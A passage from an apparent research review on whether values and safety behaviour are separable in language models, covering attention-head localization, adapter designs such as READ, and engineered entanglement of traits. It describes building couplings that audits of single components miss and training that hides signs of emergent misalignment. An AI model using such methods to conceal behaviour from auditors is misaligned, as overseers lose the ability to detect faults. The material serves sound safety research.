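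This is good evidence against finding a safety component afterwards by taking the main directions of an ordinary weight difference, but it doesn't rule out every kind of separation in a trained model. The projection acts on only one side of each weight matrix, which would usually be the output side. It would therefore fail to separate two changes that write to the same output direction but respond to different inputs. Springer and colleagues cite an experiment in which deleting 3% of a model's weights, chosen for their role in safety, made its safety collapse. This shows that safety can depend heavily on a small part of the model, but not that the part serves only safety.

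The study also provides little evidence about modules that developers build to be separate from the start. All five models learned safety in shared weights, and their training did nothing to concentrate it in particular weights. GRAM and other gradient routing methods are designed to do this, although most of the evidence for them concerns knowledge rather than behavior.

### Values in attention heads

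Researchers have found more specialization in attention heads than in weight directions. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, studied six Llama, Qwen and Yi models with 3 to 9 billion weights. They trained a simple classifier on each head's output to distinguish, for example, honest answers from dishonest ones. In Qwen3 8B, classifiers for honesty, harmlessness or helpfulness exceeded 80% accuracy on fewer than 3% of heads. Many more heads carried information about style, such as how long-winded an answer was.

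A head that contains information about a value doesn't necessarily affect the model's behavior. To test this, Ma and colleagues took the 15% of heads with the highest accuracy for each value and reduced their output almost to zero. On Llama 3.1 8B, honest answers fell from 61% to 14%, compared with an average of 40% when they suppressed the same number of random heads. Helpful answers fell from 85% to 34%, compared with 77% for random heads. The chosen heads matter more than others, although suppressing random heads also lowered both rates.

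But the same heads often contribute to several values. When Ma and colleagues suppressed the heads for honesty, harmlessness or helpfulness, the model also did worse on the other two values. For each pair of values, they examined the heads that ranked in the top 15% for both. In each of these heads, they computed a direction for each value by taking the average difference between the head's outputs on good and bad examples. They then measured the angle between the two directions.

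| Pair of values | Shared heads, Llama 3.1 8B | Mean angle | Shared heads, Qwen3 8B | Mean angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 86 | 64° | 105 | 72° |
| Harmlessness and honesty | 95 | 94° | 116 | 87° |
| Helpfulness and honesty | 89 | 84° | 117 | 80° |

The top 15% is about 154 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, so any two of these values share more than half of their heads. By chance, they would share about 23. Ma and colleagues describe the coupling between values as weak and assume in their theoretical analysis that values share few heads, but these counts don't support that assumption.

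The angles are more encouraging for separability. At 64°, a push toward harmlessness also moves the head's output 44% as far toward helpfulness (the cosine of the angle). At 94°, it moves the output very slightly away from honesty. An overseer who adjusts a direction within a head should therefore cause fewer side effects than one who removes the whole head. But a head's output in these models is a list of 128 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size are usually within about 10° of a right angle. We would therefore expect an angle close to 90° even if training had done nothing to separate the two values, and later layers can still combine them.

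Attempts to steer several values at once gave mixed results. Ma and colleagues added a combination of all six directions, including those for style, to the heads of Qwen3 8B. On one dataset, honest answers rose from 74% to 82% and helpful ones from 76% to 80%, while harmless ones fell from 70% to 66%. They attribute the fall to trade-offs between values, but it could also be chance, since the test had only 200 questions. Adding the harmlessness direction alone also hadn't improved this model's harmlessness on a different test.

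It is also unclear how much suppressing these heads affects the rest of the model. Ma and colleagues report that perplexity on ordinary text stayed the same to two decimal places in all four models they checked. Suppressing random heads also left perplexity unchanged, even though it had noticeably reduced honesty in the other test. A change that large would normally alter perplexity at least slightly, so the suppression may not have been active during this check.

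### Entangled traits

Behaviors can also be entangled, meaning that changing one changes another. Emergent misalignment is the best-known example. Keeping the adapter separate doesn't prevent entanglement, because the coupling comes partly from what the base model learned before anyone attached the adapter.

A 2026 experiment showed that developers can create such couplings on purpose by reversing the usual roles of adapter and base model. It started with an adapter that made Qwen2.5 3B write in capital letters. The adapter stayed frozen while training changed the base weights. In alternating batches, the model learned to express a love of owls with the adapter attached and to answer normally with it detached.

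The resulting base model behaved normally by itself, but it tended to name owls as its favorite animal when given a newly trained capital-letters adapter, a few examples in capitals, or a push to its internal states. Only a system prompt instruction to write in capitals had no strong effect.

In a larger model, the experiment coupled the love of owls to the misalignment caused by risky financial advice. With new adapters trained on that advice, the model named owls 91.7% of the time. With new adapters trained on two other kinds of harmful advice, it did so 64.2% and 74.2% of the time, so the love of owls was partly coupled to misalignment in general.

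This is a problem for audits that test components one at a time. The base model seems normal without an adapter, and the adapter's training data never mention owls. An auditor would see the behavior only by testing this base model with an adapter that produces the right state. Tests on another base model wouldn't reveal it, even if that model had the same architecture and behaved the same way without adapters.

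The same technique can weaken an existing coupling. Each round began by training a new adapter on bad medical advice and then freezing it. The base model was then trained to give the original model's answers to general, nonmedical questions, with and without the adapter attached. The table shows how new adapters behaved on Qwen2.5 7B before and after five rounds.

| Training data for the new adapter | Broad misalignment | Narrow misalignment |
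|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 26% → 11% | 56% → 46% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.9% → 26% | 90.3% → 91.9% |
| Dangerous sports advice | 21.5% → 8.9% | 89.5% → 90.8% |

Broad misalignment fell by about half or more in every row, including the two kinds of advice that the procedure never used. Narrow misalignment fell somewhat for medical advice and hardly changed for the others. This suggests that entanglement is partly a property of the base model that developers can train out, which would make later components more separable. However, the experiment is a proof of concept on one small model, with no test of whether the procedure damages other values.

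Like merging with a harmless adapter, this procedure also weakens a warning sign. A developer who accidentally trained an adapter on dangerous financial advice would see less general misbehavior, even though the advice was still just as dangerous. Anthropic warns that its narrow training on ethical dilemmas can also make misalignment harder to detect.

A trained value can also influence less of a model's behavior than its developer wants. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. A component from such training might be easy to remove without side effects, but only because it had little influence outside those contexts. A clean deletion is therefore weak evidence that a value is separable unless the tester has also shown that the component affects behavior in many situations.

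### Letting new adapters read but not write

A design called READ tries to control interactions between adapters instead of eliminating them. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write*, start from the two parts of a LoRA adapter. Matrix A picks out features of the input, and matrix B turns them into a change in the output. With two adapters, the combined weight change is

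Δ = B₁G₁₁A₁ + B₂(G₂₂A₂ + G₂₁A₁),

where each G is a small matrix of connections. The term with G₂₁ lets the new adapter read features that the old adapter picks out. A connection in the other direction, B₁G₁₂A₂, would let the new adapter write through the old adapter's outputs, so READ fixes it at zero. When a developer adds an adapter, training changes only the new adapter's connections, and all earlier ones stay frozen.

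As with other components trained in sequence, the newer adapter is easier to delete, because deleting it removes only the B₂ term. The older adapter is harder to delete because the newer one still uses A₁. The developer can either keep the G₂₁ connection, which leaves part of the older adapter in place, or remove the connection, which changes how the newer adapter works.

Li and colleagues say that this design preserves the old skills by construction, but it only guarantees that the old adapters' weights are preserved. The new adapter's output is still added to theirs at the same layer, and every later layer receives the sum. Behavior can therefore change even if neither component changes the other's weights, as in the example of the unit with a threshold.

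In practice, the models mostly kept their old skills. Li and colleagues added up to six adapters for classification and other benchmark tasks to two models with 3 and 4 billion weights. An addition passed if it closed at least half of the new skill's gap to a refitted model, lowered scores on the old skills by no more than 2 points on average, and lowered none by more than 5. READ passed 72 of 92 eligible additions. Most failures were on one set of difficult reasoning tasks, where the model often didn't learn the new skill well enough.

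READ also scored higher than the best of 14 merging methods in 24 of 32 sequences of additions. Its average lead across all 32 was 0.073, on scores that mostly range from 0 to 1. But READ retrains on the data for all old and new tasks at each addition, while most of the merging methods only do arithmetic on finished adapters. The extra training may explain much of the lead. Li and colleagues also compared six variants of READ, including ones with different directions of connection, and the variants' final scores were within 0.017 of one another. The read-only rule therefore had little measurable effect on the average score, whatever its benefits for rollback.

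Retraining on all the data also makes attribution harder, because the new adapter's connections may contain corrections to old skills. Joint training after a merge has a similar effect.

None of these tests involved a value, and the read-only rule may suit values less well. A new skill can be useful without changing the old ones, but a new honesty component is useful only if it changes how the model behaves when it uses its existing skills. READ still allows some of these changes, because the adapters' outputs are added together. But a developer who judged each addition by how little it changed earlier behavior would select against useful value components. A developer who uses READ should also save the component most likely to need a rollback for last.
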